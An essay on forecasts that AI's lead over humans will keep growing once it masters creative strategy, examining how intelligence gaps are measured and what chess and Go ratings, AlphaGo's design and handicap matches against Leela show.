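# Forecasts of the gap between machine and human intelligence once AI surpasses people at creative strategy

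## The forecast and the ways to measure a gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) beats the best people at some tasks and loses to ordinary people at others. According to a long-running forecast, once AI surpasses people at creative strategy, it will soon surpass them at problem-solving in general, and its lead will keep growing. Creative strategy here means the search for plans that are both original and effective against an opponent or a hard problem.

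Many people have made versions of this forecast. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea as a technological singularity. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described machines that match one person, then all of humanity combined, and then far exceed both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, collect several of these versions to dispute an assumption behind them, that intelligence lies on a single line.

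The most careful recent version of this forecast comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list properties of digital systems that improve with computing power, such as speed, memory and exact copying. They write that as computing power grows, "the gap between humans and AI systems that results from these advantages widens". People gain from faster computers too, but AI gains disproportionately.

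That wording covers only the part of the gap that comes from those properties. A system with ten times the memory and a thousand more copies has a wider lead in both, but whether it has a wider lead at solving problems depends on how much the extra computation improves its ability. Genewein and colleagues leave this open. If each equal step in ability requires exponentially more computation, progress will be slow even while computing power grows exponentially. If ability rises in proportion to computation, it will grow exponentially too.

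### Three claims that can come apart

The forecast combines three claims: AI surpasses people at creative strategy, then in most domains, and its lead then keeps growing. Each claim can be true even if the one after it is false.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo showed creative strategy, but only in the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised expert commentators and proved highly effective. Lee later called the move creative. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo as a superintelligence because it could only play Go.

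A defender of the forecast can answer that creative strategy means strategy in any field, not just in one board game, but the forecast then has little content. The wider the range of fields in which a machine must out-plan people, the more general ability it needs. If the range is wide enough, surpassing people at creative strategy is almost the same event as surpassing them at problem-solving, so it is easy to predict one from the other.

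The kind of creativity the machine has also matters. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing space of ideas (such as finding a new move in Go), and creating a new space, as quantum theory did. They suggest that AI's achievements so far, including automated proofs of new theorems, are mostly combination and exploration. A machine could be far better than people at exploring and still be worse at creating new spaces.

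Some statistical evidence suggests that creativity in AI models is partly distinct from general ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) analyzes 83 models' scores on its creativity test, which covers six domains. A single factor, a statistical summary of what the scores have in common, accounts for 81.5% of their variance. After a control for general capability, one factor still accounts for 76.8%. The test compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show where people would fall.

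A general lead does not have to grow, either. Some tasks have a best possible performance, and a machine close to it can gain little from more computing power. The lead may also stop growing because people improve or the supply of computing power levels off. A lead can also grow without becoming general. Calculators passed people at arithmetic long ago, and faster calculators extended that lead without gaining any other skill.

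### What counts as AGI and as superintelligence

The meaning of "better than people" depends on which people and which tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several standards in current use. One, common in expert surveys, requires a system to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A much higher one requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Two forecasters could agree on what every future machine will be able to do and still give very different dates because they use different standards.

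Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs roughly as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to exceed people at many tasks from the start, because today's models are already superhuman in many respects.

Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far higher. An ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably outperform such groups and work perhaps ten times faster or more.

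These two definitions are far apart. A machine could beat every living individual at nearly everything and still fall short of the ASI bar, because tens of thousands of people who divide up a problem can do things that no single person can. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level in every field, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. They also concede that their own bar is hopelessly impractical as a test. Running it would mean hiring the experts and waiting ten years.

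### A universal score that nobody can calculate

To place AGI and ASI on one continuum, Genewein and colleagues refer to the Legg-Hutter measure, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (both also among the DeepMind paper's authors) proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything a computer program could set as a task: the agent acts, and the environment returns observations and a reward. The score is the agent's average performance over all such tasks, with simpler ones weighted more:

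Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. For each environment, V is the total reward that agent π can expect in it, with a maximum of 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

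No computer can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and K cannot be computed. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can determine which ones do.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that approximates the measure. They generated random programs in a language with eight symbols, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged the rewards that simple learning agents earned in the rest. For agents of limited ability, which includes every real one, the choice of language can affect the results significantly. A language built around lists makes list-like tasks short to describe, and therefore common in the test, while one built around logic favours tasks with logical rules.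 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor entirely as a basis for the definition. If the weights given to different tasks are open to dispute, the size of any gap between two agents is too.

The scale also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a hypothetical agent that no computer could run. A machine's lead over people therefore could not grow without limit on the one measure presented as universal.

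### Measures that people can apply

Practical comparisons rely on cruder quantities. Win rate is the share of contests that the machine wins. An Elo rating turns results into a score for each player, and a 400-point lead predicts results of about ten to one. Error rate is the share of attempts that fail. Time and cost measure what each side spends to get an answer. The hardest problem solved shows the top of a system's range but not how well it does on easier problems.

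These quantities do not change in proportion. A machine that goes from winning 95% of games to winning 99% gains four percentage points in win rate and nearly 290 Elo points.

In a hypothetical case, the best human engineers and a machine each attempt 100 design problems, then 100 more of equal difficulty a year later. By then the engineers have better software, and the machine runs many copies of itself in parallel.

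| Measure | Year one: people / AI | Year two: people / AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80 / 90 | 92 / 98 | Narrows from 10 to 6 |
| Failures | 20 / 10 | 8 / 2 | Widens from 2 times fewer to 4 times fewer |
| Time per problem | 10 hours / 1 hour | 8 hours / 30 minutes | Widens from 10 times faster to 16 times faster |
| Cost per problem | $2,000 / $20 | $2,000 / $200 | Narrows from 100 times cheaper to 10 times cheaper |
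| Hardest problem solved, in hours of skilled human work | 40 / 60 | 60 / 90 | Stays at 1.5 times |

The machine is pulling away when the gap is measured by failures and time, but people are catching up when it is measured by problems solved and cost. Even a single row can support both conclusions, since the machine's speed advantage grows as a ratio while the hours it saves per problem fall from 9 to 7.5. Any claim that the lead is growing must therefore specify the task, the measure, and whether the gap is a ratio or a difference.

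Comparing unlike tasks requires a common unit. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. On AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, the paper's human sample averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. Researchers call a system jagged when it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that look similar. The later Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so it had a larger lead in mathematics than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less jagged.

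By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on the mathematics contest is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect score on the puzzles is about 1.6 above. No model can show a larger lead on either test, however capable it is. In their worked example, Morris and colleagues also clip every result at three standard deviations so that extreme scores do not dominate the rest.

Other proposals for measuring general ability also stop at about human level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would test a system on ten mental faculties and record the percentage of people it outperforms on each, a score that cannot rise once the system outperforms everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, on a scale where 100% represents human-level general intelligence. These measures are sensible for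 their intended purpose of tracking progress toward human level, but the forecast concerns what happens afterwards. Genewein and colleagues report that nobody has yet designed a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

### People are a moving baseline

Human ability changes too. A structural engineer with modern software can solve problems that the same engineer could not solve with a slide rule, and education and accumulated knowledge have similar effects. Genewein and colleagues note that, taken to an absurd extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. They therefore limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010.

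Freezing the baseline makes the definition workable, but it answers a question about people in 2010. Three other comparisons are available, and they can give different results in the same year:

- AI against unaided people, which Morris and colleagues adopt as a deliberate simplification.
- AI against people under identical conditions, with the same instructions and the same access to tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.
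- AI alone against people who work with AI.

AI's lead over unaided people could widen every year without AI alone ever pulling ahead of people who use it. Those people can always submit the AI's answer unchanged, so they do no worse than the AI as long as they know when to leave its answer alone. Genewein and colleagues consider using this second comparison to define superintelligence as the point at which adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves the result. They set this definition aside, partly because it could set a much higher threshold still.

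Tools make the machine's side of the comparison unclear too. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. They admit that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Researchers must also choose which people to sample. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. But the forecast concerns the best people, who are so rare that a representative sample will contain almost none of them. A machine can score above the 99th percentile of such a sample and still lose to the leading specialist in every field.

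### Whether a single scale exists

All of this assumes that intelligence in general can be measured, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it cannot. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that the possible goals and environments vary enormously and have no correct sorting or weighting. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different number. They call AI a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes within one domain.

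Their objection applies to the forecast of a growing lead. A graph of exploding intelligence plots intelligence against time, and if levels of intelligence have no real order, there is no quantity to explode. They also doubt that machines will surpass people in virtually every domain. They expect people to keep some strengths as long as human and artificial minds have different architectures.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution fitted people for a narrow band of tasks, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything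 computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. If they are right, a machine's large lead at some task may mostly reflect how poorly equipped people were for it.

The reply is that a broad trend can be real even when no scale captures it perfectly. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner observes both that AI models keep getting better and that they keep failing in confusing places. If machines go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a few years, the order in which they gain individual skills will matter little to anyone looking at the whole period.

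Test scores support this reply fairly well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks across 96 configurations of leading models and found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variance in scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but several factors together predicted a missing score somewhat better than one did, so a single number leaves out useful information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that one capability number predicts scores well, although some models are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

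The common trend may be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence compared with Zhu's 96. Krakauer also warns that each new model is an attempt to improve on the last, so older models tend to do worse than newer ones on everything, which by itself raises the correlations.

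Part of the forecast doesn't require a universal scale. If a machine outscored the best people on every task on an agreed list, it would be ahead however the tasks were weighted, though the size of its lead would vary from task to task. To check whether machines have passed people in most domains, anyone can count the domains where machines lead. It is harder to measure whether their general lead keeps growing, because if the lead widens on some tasks and shrinks on others, the overall trend depends on how the tasks are weighted.

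## Chess and Go ratings before and after machines won

Measuring skill at a single board game avoids the problem of weighting different tasks, because game results can be combined into one rating. Chess and Go also have detailed records of what happened after machines passed people, about twenty years of them in chess and almost ten in Go. These records make it possible to test two well-known accounts of how machines overtake people. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the other from Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997.

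### A narrow human range, or a brief contest

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay collected on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they deal only with human minds, so the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Those two people's brains have the same parts and nearly the same design, and they differ far more from a chimpanzee's brain than from each other. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and the best possible minds, all humans fall within a short stretch near the bottom.

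The essay is about the size of the human range of intelligence, but many readers drew a conclusion about speed, that AI should cross the range quickly if it is narrow. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, gives an example. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day. In that case, a machine that had only just passed people would soon be far ahead of them.

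Kasparov describes four stages in an interview with the journalist Will Dunn, which the blog Afflictor excerpts in *That Makes Us Easy Prey For Machines, In A Closed System*. He says that machines at first cannot play, then are "laughably weak", then briefly compete with people, and then are superior forever. In MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When* (2022), he calls the period of competition "almost insignificant" compared with the supremacy that follows.

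Kasparov attributes the machines' advantage to consistency. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second and still could not come close to calculating chess to the end, but it only had to choose better moves than a person on average. Kasparov told Edwards (2017), in *Machines reach the level that is impossible for humans to compete*, that even the best players get tired, or relax once they are winning. Their human opponents make mistakes too, but a machine does not.

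Kasparov's brief stage covers only the top of the human range, where machine and champion are close in strength, while the speed argument covers the whole range from beginner to champion. If machines took decades to progress from beginner to champion level and then became far stronger than the champion within a few years, Kasparov would be right and the speed argument would be wrong.

### Forty-nine years in chess and more than thirty in Go

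Chess programs took about 49 years to rise from beginner level to above the best human rating, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts. Human ratings run from about 800 Elo points for a beginner to 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about 800. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, passing Kasparov's best rating of 2851. AI Impacts does not use 1997 as the end date because Deep Blue's win in a six-game match that year does not establish that it was the stronger player overall.

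The evidence for the start date is weak because it comes from an unsourced chart in a 1999 book. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 points in about 1950, before any complete chess program existed. But even if the start date is off by ten years, the crossing still took several decades.

Grace (2020) found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of human beginners to that of the best players. They were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to show who is stronger, so Grace argues indirectly. In October 2017, a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than about 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer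 one should win more than half.

In both games, top players and programs were competitive with each other for a much shorter time. Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue in 1996 but won the match, then lost the rematch in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, he writes that he would have liked his chances in another match in 1998. In 2003 he drew two matches against programs running on servers that anyone could buy. By 2006 the best program had a higher rating than any person, so the competitive stage in chess lasted about ten years. In Go it lasted less than two years. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

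Kasparov's account therefore fits both games. The speed argument fits only the last part of the climb in Go.

### Whether a trained skill is a fair test

Katja Grace, who compiled both histories, had already used the chess record to argue against AI crossing the human range quickly. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she reasons that if narrow programs cross that range slowly in one skill after another, a system that combines those skills should not cross it much faster.

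The best reply, from a reader's comment under that article, is that a chess rating mixes general intelligence with years of chess training. Carlsen was once a beginner, and he climbed most of the range with the same brain. Training could therefore account for most of the distance from 800 to 2882, and the human range in general intelligence could still be narrow. The commenter compares this to a language model trained on general text and then trained further on British history. The extra training might raise its history score by as much as twenty years of AI progress would, but this would not show how much general models differ. People may also choose games like chess for serious competition because practice helps so much.

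This reply weakens the chess evidence, but it isn't evidence that the range in general intelligence is narrow. Evidence for that would have to come from comparing people with equal training, or AI systems with equal specialised training but different general training.

Grace offers another reason why general AI might move faster. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles in speed. She very roughly estimates that a person whose brain doubled in size would gain about 300. She starts from a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Doubling brain size is an increase of about seven standard deviations, which would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence, and she converts that into Elo points. Each step is doubtful, and the correlation may not hold for brains far outside the human range. But if the estimate is even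 partly right, AI built on the same principles as the brain could gain much more from extra hardware than chess programs did.

Alexander considers several explanations for why machines took so long to cross the human range. Human brains may vary widely because harmful mutations keep damaging them. Similarly, breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but this is little evidence of how hard it is to build a better one. Programs may also look human-level for a long time because they are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others. He finds neither explanation fully convincing and also considers that the human range may be wide, with Einstein as far from an average person as that person is from a mouse.

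If the range of human intelligence is wide, AI would need a long time to cross it, which would reassure anyone worried about fast progress. But evolution produced that whole range from an ape's brain in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works. Alexander compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

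Language models reopened the dispute. By 2025 they had spent several years between "village idiot" and "Einstein" on Yudkowsky's chart, and critics said that this refuted it. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range, but did not concede that he was wrong about how far intelligence could extend above it. He added that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the bottom of the human range only in 2024.

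His critics answer that he and his colleagues once expected this step to take days or months, so the fact that it took several years counts against them. His defenders blame the way language models learn. These models first learn to imitate human writing, most of which comes from ordinary people, so they reach an ordinary level easily, but going further is much harder. A machine that learned differently might not slow down at that level.

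Seven percent of 75 years is about five years, or a tenth of the time that chess took. That is slower than Alexander's one-day example but faster than any board game. This estimate depends on when language models entered the human range, which has no clear date because their abilities are uneven.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose and learn moves

Deep Blue relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions. That approach fails in Go, where a player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. AlphaGo needed a way to ignore most moves and to judge a position without playing it out to the end. It used two neural networks:

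- The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong human players' games.
- The value network takes a position and estimates which side will win.

DeepMind trained the value network on games the program played against itself (self-play). A copy of the policy network first played against earlier copies, and DeepMind adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy then played millions of games, and the value network learned to predict their results.

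During a match, a tree search combined the two networks. It ran thousands of simulations before every move, and each simulation had four steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising moves through positions that the search has already examined.
2. On reaching a new position, ask the policy network which moves are likely from there.
3. Estimate the winner with the value network. AlphaGo also played out a quick game from that position and averaged the two results.
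4. Pass the estimate back along the path and update the average for every move on it.

To decide which move is most promising, the search gives each move a a score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, and P is the policy network's probability for it. N is the number of simulations from this position so far, n is how many of them tried move a, and c is a constant that controls exploration. At first, P has the most influence. As simulations accumulate, the second term shrinks for moves the search has tried often, and Q matters more. The second term keeps growing for untried moves, so a long search can eventually try moves to which the policy network gives a very low probability. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has simulated most often.

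AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, used no human games. Its single network started with random settings and produced both the move probabilities and the value estimate. The program played itself, with a tree search before every move, then trained the network to predict the search's choice of moves and the final result of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training on its choices improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, a more general version from later that year, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in the same way.

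A program can surpass human players through self-play because it isn't trained to match their moves. Training a network only to imitate experts penalizes it whenever it prefers a better move than the expert's. In self-play, the rules of the game determine the winner, even if no person would have understood the winning plan. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the player always has a close opponent to learn from, and only computing power limits the supply of new games.

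The method needs rules that a computer can simulate exactly and a result that nobody disputes. Kasparov draws the same boundary. He told Edwards that machines will always dominate closed systems, where the goal is known, but that nobody should assume what they learn there carries over to open-ended ones. Having language models generate their own training data is an attempt to get similar benefits outside games.

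AlphaZero also shows that the time a machine takes to pass through the human range of ability depends on whether one counts training time or research time. It went from random moves to better chess than Stockfish, the leading conventional program, in about four hours of training, but researchers had needed sixty years to develop a program that could do this. The fastest forecasts of superintelligence assume a system like AlphaZero, whose training carries it through the human range without a pause. A system that needs new human research for every step would advance at the slower pace of that research.

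### Move 37

The standard example of creative strategy by a machine is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, when it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often make this kind of move on the fourth line, but on the fifth it normally gives away too much territory along the edge, and some commentators took it for a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. The stone later helped AlphaGo's positions across the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

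AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is an unusually clear case of creative strategy because the program estimated both how original the move was and how good it was. Its policy network, which had learned from human games, gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play there. Its search and value network still rated the move as the best available, and AlphaGo won the game. One win cannot prove that no other move was better, but AlphaGo did not find the move by chance.

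An original move can also be just an error. Kasparov attributed one of Deep Blue's moves in the first game of their 1997 match to superior intelligence, but according to Edwards, it was a mistake.

Chess programs surpassed people at the game before anyone thought them creative, whereas the forecast expects creative strategy to come first and general superiority afterwards. Kasparov told MIT Technology Review that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as an alarm clock, and programs that relied on fast search had passed every human rating by 2006. AlphaZero, which Carlsen called his hero and many players admired for its creative style, came in 2017.

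### What a rating lead predicts

The Elo system converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. With no lead, the formula gives an expected score of 50%. In 2006 Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's best. 10^(−51/400) is about 0.746, so the formula gives 1/1.746, or 57%. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, and the human record was Carlsen's 2882. For that lead of 676 points, the formula gives 98%.

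*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the strengths by ten. The table applies this to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which AI Impacts also used. The last row comes from *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the first edition with a program above 3600.

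| Year | Best program | Human record | Lead in points | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2902 | 2851 | 51 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 2008 | 3238 | 2851 | 387 | 90% | 9 |
| 2020 | 3558 | 2882 | 676 | 98% | 49 |
| 2023 | 3610 | 2882 | 728 | 98.5% | 66 |

Between 2006 and 2020 the lead grew thirteenfold in rating points, and the ratio of points won to points lost grew about 37-fold. The expected score less than doubled, and it cannot exceed 100%. The lead can therefore be presented as growing rapidly, using the ratio in the last column, or as having levelled off, using the expected score in the column before it.

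None of these expected scores comes from games between people and programs. A rating is meaningful only within the group of players whose results produced it. According to *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), program lists and the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation, use the same units for separate groups of players, so 1800 points in one is not the same as 1800 in another. The Swedish testers calibrated their list with games against people in 2000, but the programs have since gained points by beating other programs.

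The same program can have very different ratings on such lists. Stockfish 18 has 3803 points on the hobbyist list SCCT (2026), 3875 on Pohl's list (2026), and 4093 in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. Pohl now calls his unit Celo, for computer Elo, instead of Elo because he thinks no realistic human scale exists for programs this strong.

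Frederic Friedel, a science journalist who was on Kasparov's team in 1997, passes on one expert's estimate in a comment under his article *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026). The expert thought a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games against the best program. That is a score of 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 510 points. This gives a rough check on the rating lists. A program rated 3700 would be 818 points above Carlsen's record, which predicts a human score of less than 1%. The unlimited time may explain the difference, or the lists may overstate the gap.

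### Whether chess programs are still improving

The ratings of chess programs rose in an almost straight line over the decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) follows programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds an average gain of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's designers had estimated a gain of 200 points for a tenfold increase.

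*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) suggests an intuitive reason for the straight line. The number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead, so exponential growth in computer speed extends the lookahead only at a steady rate. If Elo points are the right measure of ability, this is the less dramatic of the two possibilities that Genewein and colleagues leave open, in which computing power grows exponentially but ability grows only linearly. On the ratio scale, a gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the points won for each point lost by about four. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* likewise observes, about research on Hex, Connect Four and other games, that a straight line in Elo is a power law in strength.

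Better software also raises ratings. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) tracks Stockfish's progress and finds a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The paper's conversion formula equates a doubling in speed with a gain of about 99 points. That is well above Grace's 30 to 60, so estimates of the gain from faster hardware depend heavily on the programs and test conditions.

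Chess programs improved at about the same average rate before and after they passed people. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, according to AI Impacts' figures, and the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 42 a year from 2006 to 2023. The gains in the second period were very uneven, however. The top rating rose by about 150 points a year between 2006 and 2008, partly because the 2008 program ran on a faster, multi-core computer. It then rose by about 27 a year until 2020 and 18 a year from 2020 to 2023.

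Go programs improved much faster than chess programs around the time they overtook the best human players. DeepMind rated the October 2015 version of AlphaGo at 3144 points, the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3739, and AlphaGo Zero at 5185. That is a gain of about 2000 points in two years, roughly what chess programs gained in half a century. The comparison is imperfect because draws are very rare in Go, so a small advantage in skill produces more wins than it does in chess. Still, machines' lead over people can grow very fast after a new method arrives, as it did in Go, or at the same pace as before, as it did in chess.

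More recent chess results are mixed on whether progress is slowing. On Pohl's list, Stockfish rose from 3811 points with version 16, in June 2023, to 3905 with version 19, in September 2026, or about 29 points a year. Progress was fastest between the last two versions. The gains announced by Stockfish's developers look even steadier. Version 7 gained around 60 points over its predecessor, and version 11 gained 50. The gains were up to 50 points for version 16, up to 46 each for versions 17 and 18, and up to 44 for version 19.

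But the tests have changed. Top programs now draw almost every game they play against each other from the normal starting position, so in 2023 Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings for their main progress tests. They and Pohl now start games from positions that give White a large advantage, and each program plays both sides. Even then, 63% of the 39,000 games in Pohl's current test were draws. White won all but 41 of the rest.

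The measured improvement from one version of a chess program to the next can depend on the openings used in the test games. Stockfish 18 is up to 46 rating points stronger than version 17 in the developers' tests and 29 points stronger in Pohl's. On the SCCT list, which uses what its author calls strong openings, the difference is only 3 points, less than the margin of error, and 73% of the two programs' games were draws. The newer version plays better from difficult positions, but in ordinary chess its opponents already defend well enough to draw, so the improvement wins few extra games.

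In 2020, AI Impacts knew of no upper limit to chess performance. The high draw rates between programs do not establish one, but they make it hard to show that one program is stronger than another. Further progress makes little practical difference in games against people, because Stockfish 18 is already stronger than any person, even on old or cheap hardware. A better program can increase its winning margin only if it gives its human opponent a head start.

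## What superhuman players can and cannot do against people

A handicap makes the result of a game between a person and a top program uncertain again. In chess, the program starts without one or more of its pieces, which players call giving odds. In Go, the person starts with extra stones. The handicap at which the two sides score about equally measures the machine's lead in pieces or stones, which are easier to interpret than rating points.

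Handicap games also test an idea behind many versions of the forecast, that a good enough strategist can win with fewer resources. By the usual values (a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), each side in chess starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. A program that starts without a knight gives up 8% of this, without a rook 13%, and without a queen 23%.

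### Chess with a missing knight, rook or queen

In 2020 a chess program could not start a game without one of its knights and still expect to beat a grandmaster. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes his match at knight odds against Komodo, one of the leading programs of the time. He blundered and lost the first game but won the match convincingly. At the time, that first game was the only official win by a program over a grandmaster in a rapid game at knight odds.

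Programs have since become much better at playing with a handicap, mainly because volunteers have worked on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A normal chess program plans for an opponent who replies perfectly. If it starts without a knight, it would lose to such an opponent whatever it played, so it has little reason to prefer one move to another. Leela's developers first added a setting called contempt, which makes the program plan for a weaker opponent. They later trained separate networks for particular handicaps, which *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes as much stronger than contempt alone.

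Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about computer chess, explains that finding the best moves matters much less in these games than creating and keeping tension. Leela often sacrifices another pawn or two to do so. Its plans are original, but they work only because its opponents are human. Against perfect play, they would lose faster than ordinary moves would.

Grandmasters now struggle in fast games against the chess engine Leela even at knight odds, where Leela starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the American grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. He won none of the ten games played with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost a knight-odds match 14–2. He also lost a rook-odds match 9.5–4.5, although he had expected a rook to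 make more of a difference, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a queen-odds match played at an even faster speed.

The rook result suggests quick progress. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the new rook-odds program would perform like a player rated between 2300 and 2500, which is below most grandmasters. However, that estimate was for rapid games, and Nakamura's match was blitz.

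More thinking time helps people a great deal. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated about 200 points below Liang, played eight knight-odds games against Leela at the slow speed of traditional tournaments. He led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

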